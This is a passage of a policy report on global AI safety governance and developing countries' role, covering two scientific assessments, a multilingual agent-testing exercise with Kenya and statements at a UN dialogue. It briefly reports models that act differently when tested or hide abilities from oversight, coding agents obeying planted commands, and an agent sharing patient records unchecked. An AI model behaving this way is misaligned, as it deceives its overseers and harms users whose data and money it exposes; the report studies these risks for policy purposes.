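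Public test scores don't give these governments enough evidence. The UN Scientific Panel reports that the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, so the test can barely separate one strong model from another. Models may also have memorised answers that were online. More seriously, some models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so even an honest developer's results could be misleading.

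### The International AI Safety Report

The older of the two scientific assessments began at the Bletchley summit. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it and published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) released the second edition in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. More than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed. The UK's safety institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, provided the secretariat.

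Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each have a nominee on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the UK government's page on the report, the seats go to countries that were invited to Bletchley. The panel has therefore hardly grown as the summits have expanded. Apart from Mexico and New Zealand, every country on it was an original signatory of the Bletchley Declaration. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African members. The United States, home of most frontier developers, is the only original signatory missing from the 2026 list, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the draft.

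The advisers comment on the science in the International AI Safety Report, the writers decide what to change, and Bengio has final responsibility for the text. Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, but they cannot remove findings from the AI report. The drawback is that they don't have to accept those findings.

Bengio and colleagues set out the competing views where experts disagree. For example, some economists expect new jobs to offset those that AI replaces, while others expect widespread automation to cut employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues also use four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration. A finance ministry can plan more easily with these scenarios than with a single forecast that many experts reject.

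The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the second concentrates on frontier risks, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN Scientific Panel. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In one cybersecurity competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI, but it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

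The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that safety testing before release had become harder. Twelve companies published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025, although most such measures remained voluntary.

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work, and one that waits for proof may act too late. Their own report illustrates the risk of waiting, because it covers only evidence published before December 2025. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 probably does not meet their definition of lost control, which requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining it. But when the attack happened, a ministry that relied on the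 report had evidence about AI agents that was more than seven months old.

### The UN Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel in August 2025, in the same resolution that created the UN Dialogue. Secretary-General Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote, but it opposed the appointments as an overreach by the UN, and only Paraguay voted with it.

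The members of the UN Scientific Panel come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight are from African countries. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The Panel had little time before the UN Dialogue in July. It first met in March and wrote its preliminary report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online. It was to consult outside experts more widely after publication, and its first full report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026).

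The UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report covers far more than frontier safety, including health, schools, jobs, human rights and children. The Panel warns that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases in which they do not are accumulating. Attackers who planted harmful commands in documentation or code that popular coding agents consult got the agents to carry them out up to 84% of the time. The Panel also found that current oversight methods would miss a model that conceals its abilities or intentions.

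One of the most useful findings for developing countries is that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies favour large firms and formal jobs. A labour ministry in a country where most people work informally can learn little from these studies. The Panel can point out this gap, but cannot fill it by reviewing the same research.

Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the realities of the AI divide as "independently verified" in the United Nations press release. This was an overstatement, because the Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research and it does not audit developers' data.

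The Panel published its September 2026 brief on AI agents about two months after the attack on Hugging Face that the brief described, so the Panel can work much faster than an annual report would allow. But it still needs companies and outside investigators to establish what happened.

### How independent is the Panel?

In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres called the Panel the first global, "fully independent" scientific body of its kind. Critics think this independence is not yet established. In its defence, the Panel says each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The members controlled the content, and the UN University staff who helped with drafting answered to them on substance.

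These are real safeguards, but they deal mainly with direct orders. Gill's office coordinates the secretariat, and nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or other support. The report lists members' countries but not their employers, so readers cannot tell from the list who works for an AI company.

The Panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It makes no formal recommendations, which should help governments that disagree about regulation to use the same evidence. But it does lean towards some policies. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and suggests that Guterres's proposed fund for AI may help. Both ideas would give the UN more to do, which may give sceptics reason to doubt the Panel's independence, though it doesn't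 show that anyone interfered with the findings. That independence will be better tested when the Panel has to publish something that the UN or its donors dislike.

The two scientific assessments also overlap. Bengio leads both, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are members of the Panel as well as senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. According to Mila, Bengio's institute, other researchers there also contributed to the Panel's report. Both groups describe the "evidence dilemma" in similar terms. A government should not count their agreement on a point as two separate confirmations.

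| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 |
| Writers | More than 30 experts, led by Bengio | 40 members, with drafting support from the UN University |
| Role of governments | 29 countries nominate advisers, as do the EU, the OECD and the UN | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
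| Disagreement | Writers weigh reviewers' comments; Bengio has final responsibility | Broad consensus; no member has to endorse every point |
| Secretariat | The UK's safety institute and Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Policy recommendations | None | None formally, though it favours some options |
| Publications | Interim report in 2024; full reports in 2025 and 2026 | Preliminary report and a brief on AI agents in 2026; full report due in 2027 |

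### The network of safety institutes

Neither group of scientists tests models, but safety institutes do. The US institute founded an international network of them in November 2024, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* from NIST, the American standards agency. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya is the only member that is not rich, although Singapore negotiates with the developing countries at the UN. Brazil, China and India are not members.

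KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that the Kenyan envoy, Ambassador Thigo, hoped the network would share knowledge and prevent "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation".

In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and made the UK its coordinator (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*). It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits much of what the network publishes, which is about how to test models rather than which ones are dangerous. But the members had worked on testing methods from the start, so the new name is weak evidence that they have abandoned safety.

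In a joint exercise in February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led tests of whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages. The tests covered ten languages and five categories of harm, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The next exercise, which the network published with its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, tested agents instead of conversation.

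### Testing agents in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this third round. Every member of the network except the United States took part. In the main strand, they tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

They did not name the models. Model A was large, and its developer keeps the weights private. Model B was smaller, with weights that anyone can download. Each model received 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools, so that it could attempt a bank transfer, say, without moving real money. There were three kinds of task:

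- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent should ignore the instruction.
- The user makes an ordinary request that is unclear or carries a risk the user has not noticed, such as posting text that contains a password. The agent should ask for clarification or leave out the sensitive part.

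Singapore's institute ran the tests, and people at the participating institutes marked each agent's steps and final answer as a pass or a fail. Across the nine languages, Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average and Model B about 23%. Some pass rates reached 99% in the previous exercise, which tested conversation, but the two sets of tests are not directly comparable.

Kenya's institute analysed the Kiswahili results. The table combines its figures for fraud and leaks.

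| Kind of task in Kiswahili | Number of tasks | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 33% | 13% |
| Harmless request with a hidden instruction | 38 | 79% | 32% |
| Unclear or unknowingly risky request | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| All tasks | 156 | 51% | 20% |

An agent could fail a task by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use a tool properly. But most of the Kiswahili tasks were openly harmful requests that the agents should have refused, and even the stronger model passed only a third of them. In one case, Model A shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had consented.

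The UN Scientific Panel warns that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. This exercise only partly supports that claim. The two models combined did slightly better in English, but Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages and types of risk. Model A did a little better in Kiswahili than its average. With one run per language and so few tasks, a difference of a few percentage points means little.

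The team also had two other models judge the agents. In Kiswahili, these models disagreed with the human markers in about 40% of cases, and across most languages they tended to be too lenient. In one task, the user wanted money moved from stolen accounts, and the judge models treated the request as harmless. A government therefore cannot yet replace fluent local speakers with an automated judge, even though that would be the cheapest way to test models in its own languages.

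### What Kenya contributed

The Kenyan institute also wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. The UN Scientific Panel notes that testers in London or Tokyo could easily overlook a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. Kenya's analysts recommended investing in human markers who are fluent in Kiswahili and adapting the judge models to it.

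They had a smaller role in the cybersecurity strand. The UK, the EU and Australia ran those tests on two more unnamed models, whose weights are public, and Kenya helped with the analysis alongside Canada and South Korea. In terms of the four degrees of inclusion, Kenya helped shape the tests' content and gained practice in checking results, while richer members ran the models.

Some of the cybersecurity findings could help an institute with little money. Seah and colleagues found that running each task ten times instead of five barely reduced the uncertainty. Both models also reached diminishing returns before one million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), although the limit was 2.5 million. Newer agents may make better use of extra tokens, so a small institute should repeat the token test before relying on its result.

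The network has since turned such lessons into its first guidance for outside evaluators, completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul in 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's safety institute, AISI, summarises the guidance, which covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out what a model can really do. France's institute added that evaluators with few resources should first identify the decision the test will inform, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something.

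### What a government can do without testers

A ministry with no testing staff can still use this material to question a supplier. When buying a chatbot for clinics, for example, it can require tests in the languages patients speak, with fluent speakers checking the answers. The UN Scientific Panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Finding such errors takes patience and a good knowledge of the language, but no expertise in frontier AI.

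The ministry cannot use the joint exercise to choose between products, because the models are anonymous. It also cannot assume that the results apply to a newer version or to the same model with different tools. The Panel recommends testing the whole system as people will use it, so a good result from Singapore may not be enough evidence for using a system in Addis Ababa.

A government with some technical staff can also run its own tests. It can download a model with public weights and test it without anyone's permission. It can test a private model through the service the developer sells, which shows how the released product behaves, including whether its safeguards work in a local language.

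To answer the hardest questions about frontier safety, evaluators need more access than a customer gets. They may need a version of the model without safeguards to measure what it could do for someone who got around them. To look for hidden deception, they may need to examine the model's internal activity, and the UN Scientific Panel notes that outsiders can do this for private models only if developers grant deeper access. They also need access before release if their findings are to affect the decision to release the model. Kenya's institute may know better than any developer how a mobile-money scam works, but it still needs permission from a company, and perhaps from the US government, to run these tests.

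## Which developing countries are missing, and what limits those that attend?

Kenya has a safety institute and a place in the network that tests models. Most developing countries have neither, and in 2024 most had not joined any of the main international initiatives on AI. A UN advisory body examined seven of these initiatives and found that 118 of the 193 UN member states had taken part in none, while seven had taken part in all of them. Since then, India and the UN have opened large meetings to almost every government, so fewer countries are left out entirely. The harder problem now is how much a government can do once it attends, especially if it has few diplomats and no technical adviser and is negotiating over a draft that others wrote.

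### How the UN counted 118 missing countries

The figures come from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisers examined seven initiatives from outside the UN that involved more than one region:

- the OECD's AI Principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
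- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)

Only 31 countries had taken part in three or more of these, and another 44 in one or two. The gaps were very uneven across the UN's regional groups:

| Regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
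| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 61% |

The six African countries that had joined at least one of these groups or agreements appear to be Egypt (which adheres to the OECD's AI principles), Senegal (a member of the Global Partnership on AI), South Africa (a G20 member), and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda (which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration).

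This result depends largely on what the list includes. Only the seven G7 members have a full score, and no other country could have one, because the list includes a statement by G7 ministers. The OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership also share many members with the G7, so a rich country could score several times for belonging to groups with much the same members.

The advisers left out UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024. If they had included either resolution, almost no country would have scored zero, because the Assembly adopted both without a vote. They also left out regional agreements, and gave no country credit for belonging to the African Union or the European Union.

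The list also mixes different kinds of participation. A government could endorse the Bletchley Declaration with a single decision, whereas the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, took about two years to draft. According to Okolo and Raji, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate and draft it, but no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025.

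Still, the list suits the advisers' question, because a resolution that every state accepts doesn't show who belongs to the smaller groups where officials work out the details. The advisers found some selectivity understandable while governments were experimenting, and noted that outsiders can join several of these initiatives later. But they doubted that countries would join fast enough to keep up with the technology. They also thought small groups could undermine their own goals, since compatible rules and worldwide safety depend on the excluded countries too.

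### What has changed since 2024

The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit (coincidentally the same number that the UN had found missing). Several countries that had been in none of the seven initiatives endorsed the declaration, including Botswana, Ethiopia and Tanzania, according to the list from the Embassy of India, Belgrade. But 103 UN members have not endorsed it. If the declaration were added to the UN's list, the number of African countries in none of the initiatives would fall only from 48 to about 40.

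The UN Dialogue changes the count much more, since by most accounts only 20 to 30 UN members stayed away. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), an account of a meeting the day after the Dialogue, reports a lower turnout of over 100 countries, with some 2,200 participants, but these figures may have been provisional. Even by that count, far more governments were in Geneva than had joined any of the seven initiatives. But listening to a two-day discussion is a much weaker form of participation than endorsing a text, let alone drafting one.

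Like Western-led groups, China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization has gaps in its membership. Participants in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that few African countries had joined it, although 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by late July 2026.

The Global Index for AI Safety 2025 offers a less useful statistic. Only six of the 40 countries it covered had signed all five of the international AI safety declarations and initiatives it tracked. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a report from a Chinese-backed technology forum, presents this as a sign of a severe lack of participation. But the forum doesn't name the five texts or the six countries when it gives the figure, and some governments may have refused to sign a text rather than never been invited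 to. The United States and the UK, for example, turned down the Paris Statement, which may be one of the five. The sample of 40 also leaves out most of the developing world.

### Kenya, India and Ethiopia

Developing countries have very different experiences of these talks. The table compares three of them across the main forums, using the four degrees of inclusion (presence, agenda, text and checking). Ethiopia is one of the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest and most economically vulnerable states.

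| Forum | Kenya | India | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Presence: endorsed a text at all four | Presence, agenda and text: endorsed a text at all four and hosted one | Presence: endorsed only the New Delhi text |
| G7 | Presence: partner country in 2026 | Presence: partner country in 2026 | None |
| OECD | No seat | Presence as a Key Partner; agenda and text within the Global Partnership | No seat |
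| Safety-institute network | Presence, text and some checking: wrote test tasks and analysed results | None, despite having its own institute | None |
| UN | Formal right to presence, agenda and text | Formal right to presence, agenda and text | Formal right to presence, agenda and text |

India has the most influence over agendas and texts. It chose the themes for New Delhi, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits India and the African Union with actively helping to shape the results of the Paris summit. India also chaired the Global Partnership in 2024. Under its leadership, according to the ITU, members called for a more diverse membership, particularly from low- and middle-income countries.

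India announced its own safety institute in January 2025 but does not belong to the network that works out how to test frontier models. Kenya is a member, although its economy is far smaller. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, calls Kenya's membership "significant symbolic progress" but warns that the members' capacities remain unequal and that their shared tests may not reflect other languages and societies. Kenya's work on the Kiswahili tests addresses part of this concern, but only for one language.

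Ethiopia did not endorse the Bletchley or Seoul texts, and its only link to the Paris statement was the African Union Commission's signature. Lack of interest is a poor explanation for this absence, since Ethiopia had published an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Everything in its column comes from either India's open invitation or UN membership, so a different summit host could easily leave it out again.

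Poverty alone doesn't explain this, because Rwanda is also a least developed country. It endorsed the texts from Bletchley and Seoul, and in April 2025 it hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa, which drew over 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries. Rwanda invested in AI diplomacy, and its early invitation to Bletchley also helped it get more invitations and brought it a seat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report.

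### What holds delegations back

The crowded calendar is the best-documented obstacle. For the summer of 2026, Tanner and colleagues list the G7 summit in mid-June, an American-led meeting on AI supply chains in Washington on 25 and 26 June, the UN Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, China's World AI Conference from 17 to 20 July and a series of Asia-Pacific meetings later that month. Two other UN events, the ITU's AI for Good summit and the annual forum on the information society, overlapped with the Dialogue in Geneva. Holding them in one city saves airfares, but an embassy with one digital policy official can cover only some of the sessions.

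Sengupta cites a count of more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance by October 2023, before the first summit. Different ministries also tend to follow different UN bodies. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence notes that UNESCO deals with ministries of education, science and culture, while the ITU deals with ministries of telecommunications. So even if a government has several people who understand AI, they may not work together.

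Travel money is uncertain because the General Assembly left support for delegates to the UN Dialogue to voluntary donations. The UN has largely followed the advisory body's suggestion to hold such a dialogue alongside existing meetings in New York and Geneva, where most governments already have diplomats. This helps the diplomats more than the specialists back home. Visas may be another barrier for specialists and civil society groups without diplomatic passports, but the Global Network Initiative does not mention them in its accounts of the Geneva discussions, so it is hard to tell how many people visa problems kept away.

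The evidence that late documents disadvantage small delegations is mostly circumstantial. The New Delhi declaration, which many people expected on a Friday, came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A large delegation can keep a lawyer at the venue for another day, but a minister with one aide and a return flight may have to leave. Three countries endorsed the text a few days later, perhaps because they needed more time to consult their capitals or because they decided late.

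Language causes problems in at least two ways. The UN interprets its formal meetings into six languages, but a good deal of technical work on AI is in English. Okolo and Raji note that the leading degree courses are concentrated in the United States and the UK, and that universities teach many AI courses in English. Participants in Geneva also asked for "language equity", by which they partly meant that countries should be able to run AI in their own languages, a serious problem but a separate one from following a negotiation.

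The shortage of technical advisers probably matters most for frontier safety. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, where companies can offer better pay and equipment. They also found that only about 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and a diplomat from a country without one may have no instructions on AI.

Suppose a draft would require developers to share the results of dangerous-capability tests with "competent national authorities". A delegate needs to know whether her country has such an authority, whether its staff could interpret the results, and whether "results" includes the test conditions. If she has nobody to ask, she will probably stay silent or support a larger country's wording, even though her country will be recorded as present.

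The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is preparing its own AI safety report for the Geneva summit in 2027 that will focus on how weak institutions and dependence on foreign suppliers make AI riskier. The report could give such delegates evidence to argue a case, but it can't replace an adviser who can answer questions during a negotiation.

Sengupta cites research finding that nearly two-thirds of more than 470 documents on AI governance came from Europe, the United States and China, and very few from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. This is a crude measure of who writes the rules, because one treaty matters more than dozens of guidelines. But it fits Okolo and Raji's complaint that countries often receive a text to sign after others have drafted it, which the two do not regard as inclusion.

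Participants at the event in Geneva the day after the Dialogue made a similar criticism of the UN. They thought it had created places for exchange but had not made clear how contributions shaped the results, or moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency". Only 19 of the 180 attendees represented governments, so this is mainly the view of civil society and researchers. Developing-country officials may agree, but they may also value attending for the contacts and information, even when it doesn't change a text.

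The World Internet Conference blames rich countries for setting standards first and leaving latecomers to bear the costs of compliance. This criticism seems fair, but one of its remedies could make matters worse. It wants to assess countries' participation continuously and link the results to their reputations, mainly to discourage governments from withdrawing. Poor countries could get bad ratings because they couldn't afford to send delegates, and the ratings might not deter powerful countries, which can ignore them.

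### Negotiating as a group

A small delegation can save effort by negotiating with others. At the UN, the Group of 77, which now has over 130 members, often agrees on a common position and lets one delegation present it. One well-informed diplomat can then read a difficult draft on behalf of many countries. The members want different things, though. India, Kenya and Singapore have safety institutes, while other members have no AI policy. Such a group can easily agree to ask for funding, but it may struggle to take a precise position on when a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

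Many African governments will endorse an AI text from their own region. Forty-nine of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at the summit in Rwanda, about four times as many as the twelve African states that endorsed the New Delhi text. The two texts differ in content, so the comparison doesn't prove that more states endorsed the Africa Declaration because it was African. But the 49 endorsements are good evidence that African governments are willing to commit themselves on AI.

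The African Union's 2024 strategy, however, mostly concerns how to develop, use and govern AI within Africa. The guide that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, published the same year helps companies and governments assess AI systems. It divides the systems into three levels of risk and provides case studies and templates. The guide is of practical help to a ministry, but neither text gives a delegate much to say in negotiations about tests on an unreleased frontier model. Okolo and Raji also warn that differences in wealth and readiness among ASEAN members may hinder their use of the guide.

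A regional group could solve more of the problem if its members shared technical advisers as well as issuing joint statements. Pacific island states may have the most to gain, because they are small and far from every venue. Okolo and Raji recommend that these states cooperate more closely, though on national strategies and regulation rather than negotiations abroad. It is hard to tell whether regional groups' joint positions have changed any international text on frontier safety.

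### Who pays for capacity-building

In August 2025, Secretary-General Guterres presented a report (A/79/966) to the General Assembly on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. The World Internet Conference, citing the report, describes several options. Development banks could set up special AI funds or issue bonds, and governments and companies could pool money to build computing centres in developing countries. Creditors could reduce a country's debt when it meets an agreed target, such as training a certain number of specialists.

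These methods suit computing centres much better than participation in talks, because investors can earn money from a computing centre but not from an official's trip to New York or a technical adviser's two-year post. Helping countries take part in talks is cheap by comparison, but it requires grant funding.

Guterres asked governments to support his options when he addressed the Security Council in September 2025, but according to the United Nations transcript, he mentioned no donor or sum. In July 2026, nearly a year after his report, the UN Scientific Panel was still discussing a fund for AI as a proposal. That month, participants in Geneva called financing the "largest and least-discussed dimension of the AI divide". The South Centre (2026), a policy institute that developing countries run together, told the UN Dialogue that governments needed to back their commitments with financing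 and measurable progress. Some donors may have given money in the meantime, but these statements suggest that none had made a large contribution.

The Africa Declaration comes with a proposed fund of $60 billion, several hundred times the £80 million that the UK and its partners announced at Bletchley. Supporters want the fund to reduce the risk of investing in young companies and to build infrastructure. If governments and investors ever provide the money, more African countries may be able to train and test models, but the proposal does not obviously help them negotiate.

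There is also little evidence that existing help works. The UN's catalogue of capacity-building initiatives shows the amount of activity but not what officials could do afterwards. The World Internet Conference complains that most help comes as short projects, without lasting support. A donor could learn a lot by checking whether a country it had helped brought a technical adviser to the next meeting, proposed any changes to a text and, two years later, still employed the people who had been trained.

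The UN could start collecting such evidence soon. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue talked about deeper regional inclusion and capacity-building before the second session, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

### Presidents and executives in one commission

The AI for Good Global Commission tries to give some developing countries direct contact with the industry instead. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, launched it on 2 July 2026 with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the ITU. Tanner and colleagues put its membership at roughly 44. Its members include leaders from Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

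The founders modelled the new commission on an earlier one on broadband, and it has a similar priority, which is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. It first met on 8 July, during the AI for Good summit. Some of the companies on it stand to gain customers if it succeeds. This gives them less reason to spend the meetings on the dangers of their own models, though it is no reason to reject their help.

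The Commission gives the few governments that belong a seat and some influence over an agenda, but no binding text to shape and no means to check a developer's claims. Togo's leader can, however, now question Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in person, which most governments can't easily do. It is too early to know whether this will help anyone. The companies could easily make it more useful by letting technical staff from the African members question their safety teams between meetings.

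## Do developing countries want to talk about something other than frontier safety?

Developing countries mostly do want to talk about other things, judging by what their governments said at the UN Dialogue in July 2026. Ministers had three minutes each, and those from developing countries spent most of it on computing power, skills, languages and money. But several also made proposals that would suit a frontier safety agenda, and hardly any dismissed the risks of AI. These ministers objected more to living with risks and rules that other countries had made.

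### What the UN consultation can show

In the consultation before the Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, only governments put capacity-building first. The ITU reported that most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic effects.

The ITU gave one result for all governments together, so it doesn't show how Germany's answer differed from Ghana's, or whether poor countries chose development over safety. A rich government might also put capacity-building first because it runs aid programmes and thinks the UN is good at this kind of work. The ITU's announcement doesn't include how many governments replied or how close the ranking was. Most UN members are developing countries, so the result probably reflects their views to some extent, but that is a guess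 about which governments replied.

A ranking also doesn't show what anyone opposes, since a government that puts capacity-building first and safety second may want a lot of both. "Safety" is a broad word here. Someone worried about chatbots that give children bad advice could have ranked it first, and so could someone worried about biological weapons.

The gap may be partly between governments and their own citizens, not only between rich and poor countries. The submissions came from every region, and most groups other than governments put safety first, so some people in developing countries probably did too.

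### What delegates said in Geneva

The statements in Geneva are better evidence, because each has a known speaker. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (2026), called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase and warns that developing countries may come to depend on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data.

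The Group of 77 asked for permanent work on capacity-building, voluntary funding for it, a Dialogue that arranges practical partnerships, and better coordination among UN bodies. It wanted to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partners.

Safety comes near the end of the Group's written text. The members call transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against bias essential, but add that countries need concrete support to apply these principles. Delegates in the hall probably never heard this passage. In *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the first day, Uruguay's speech breaks off before it, apparently because the organisers switched off microphones when speakers ran out of time.

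Zambia's ambassador then spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, through which China promised to help other countries develop AI. The group made a more specific request on safety, asking countries to share risk-assessment tools and safety-testing data.

The table compares the two groups with four countries. These countries show the range of views but are not a representative sample, and their rows cover only what their speakers said aloud.

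| Speaker | Access | Safety | Sovereignty | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Infrastructure, financing, technology transfer and fair access to data | Important, but countries need support to achieve it | National sovereignty and "policy space", or room to set their own policies | Not mentioned |
| Group of Friends | Equal right to develop and use AI; open models; help with data centres | Shared risk-assessment tools and test data | "technological sovereignty"; developers must obey local law | Not mentioned |
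| Kenya | Affordable computing power, representative data, safe and accessible models | Compatible rules as a common baseline for safety | A meaningful part in setting standards | Safe use of AI where decisions affect people's rights |
| Indonesia | Cloud services, computing power and AI in local languages | Human oversight; children's safety online | No single set of rules for every country | "at the heart of AI governance" |
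| Cambodia | Rules that widen access and encourage innovation | Training for regulators; exchange of information on new capabilities and incidents | A national framework of its own | Not mentioned |
| Eswatini | Computing power, research and local innovation | Enforceable rules that auditors can check; AI under human authority | "sovereign capability" and respect for different cultures | A standard that algorithms must meet |

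These speakers and richer countries do not split neatly over whether to mention human rights. An analysis on EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in either group's statement or in Japan's. Uruguay, which read out the Group of 77's text, mentioned them in its own national statement. A bloc this large tends to leave out whatever some members dislike, so an omission is weak evidence of any one member's views. That probably applies to omissions of frontier risk too.

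Eswatini's prime minister came closest to the concern about loss of control. He said that AI systems must not "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority", and that voluntary principles were not enough. Cambodia asked for information on new capabilities and incidents, a request that a safety institute might also make. On the second day, Bahrain, which is rich but negotiates with the Group of 77, said it was leading early work on a study for a global treaty on AI risks, according to the United Nations transcript.

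None of these speakers used the term "frontier AI" or mentioned biological weapons. They were mostly talking about AI in general, so it would be wrong to count them as supporters of the Bletchley agenda, though they did not reject it.

### The case that frontier safety is a rich countries' agenda

One argument against focusing on frontier safety is that people in developing countries have urgent needs now, while the worst dangers of frontier models are speculative and rules to prevent them may make the technology harder to get. If so, a developing country's government that spends its scarce diplomatic time on frontier safety is mainly serving other people's interests. Few people make this argument in full, but its parts came up repeatedly around the Geneva meeting.

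The claim about present needs is the easiest to support. Okolo and Raji cite ITU figures from 2024 showing that only 27% of people in low-income countries have access to the internet. The African Union's AI strategy, which they also describe, sorts the risks into four kinds:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that strain water supplies
- system-level risks, meaning bias, discrimination and poor data protection
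- structural risks, such as unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, including misinformation, damage to democracy and the loss of local knowledge

Neither loss of control nor biological weapons has its own category. The environmental risks come first because foreign companies have polluted parts of Africa through mining and oil production. Governments there have good reason to ask who will be harmed by a new industry.

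Southern civil society groups are blunter, and call for "a South-led AI paradigm" based on development, human rights and environmental sustainability (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports that the two coalitions in its title believe AI has strengthened "neocolonial structures of development". They say a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity.

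### Why present needs don't settle the matter

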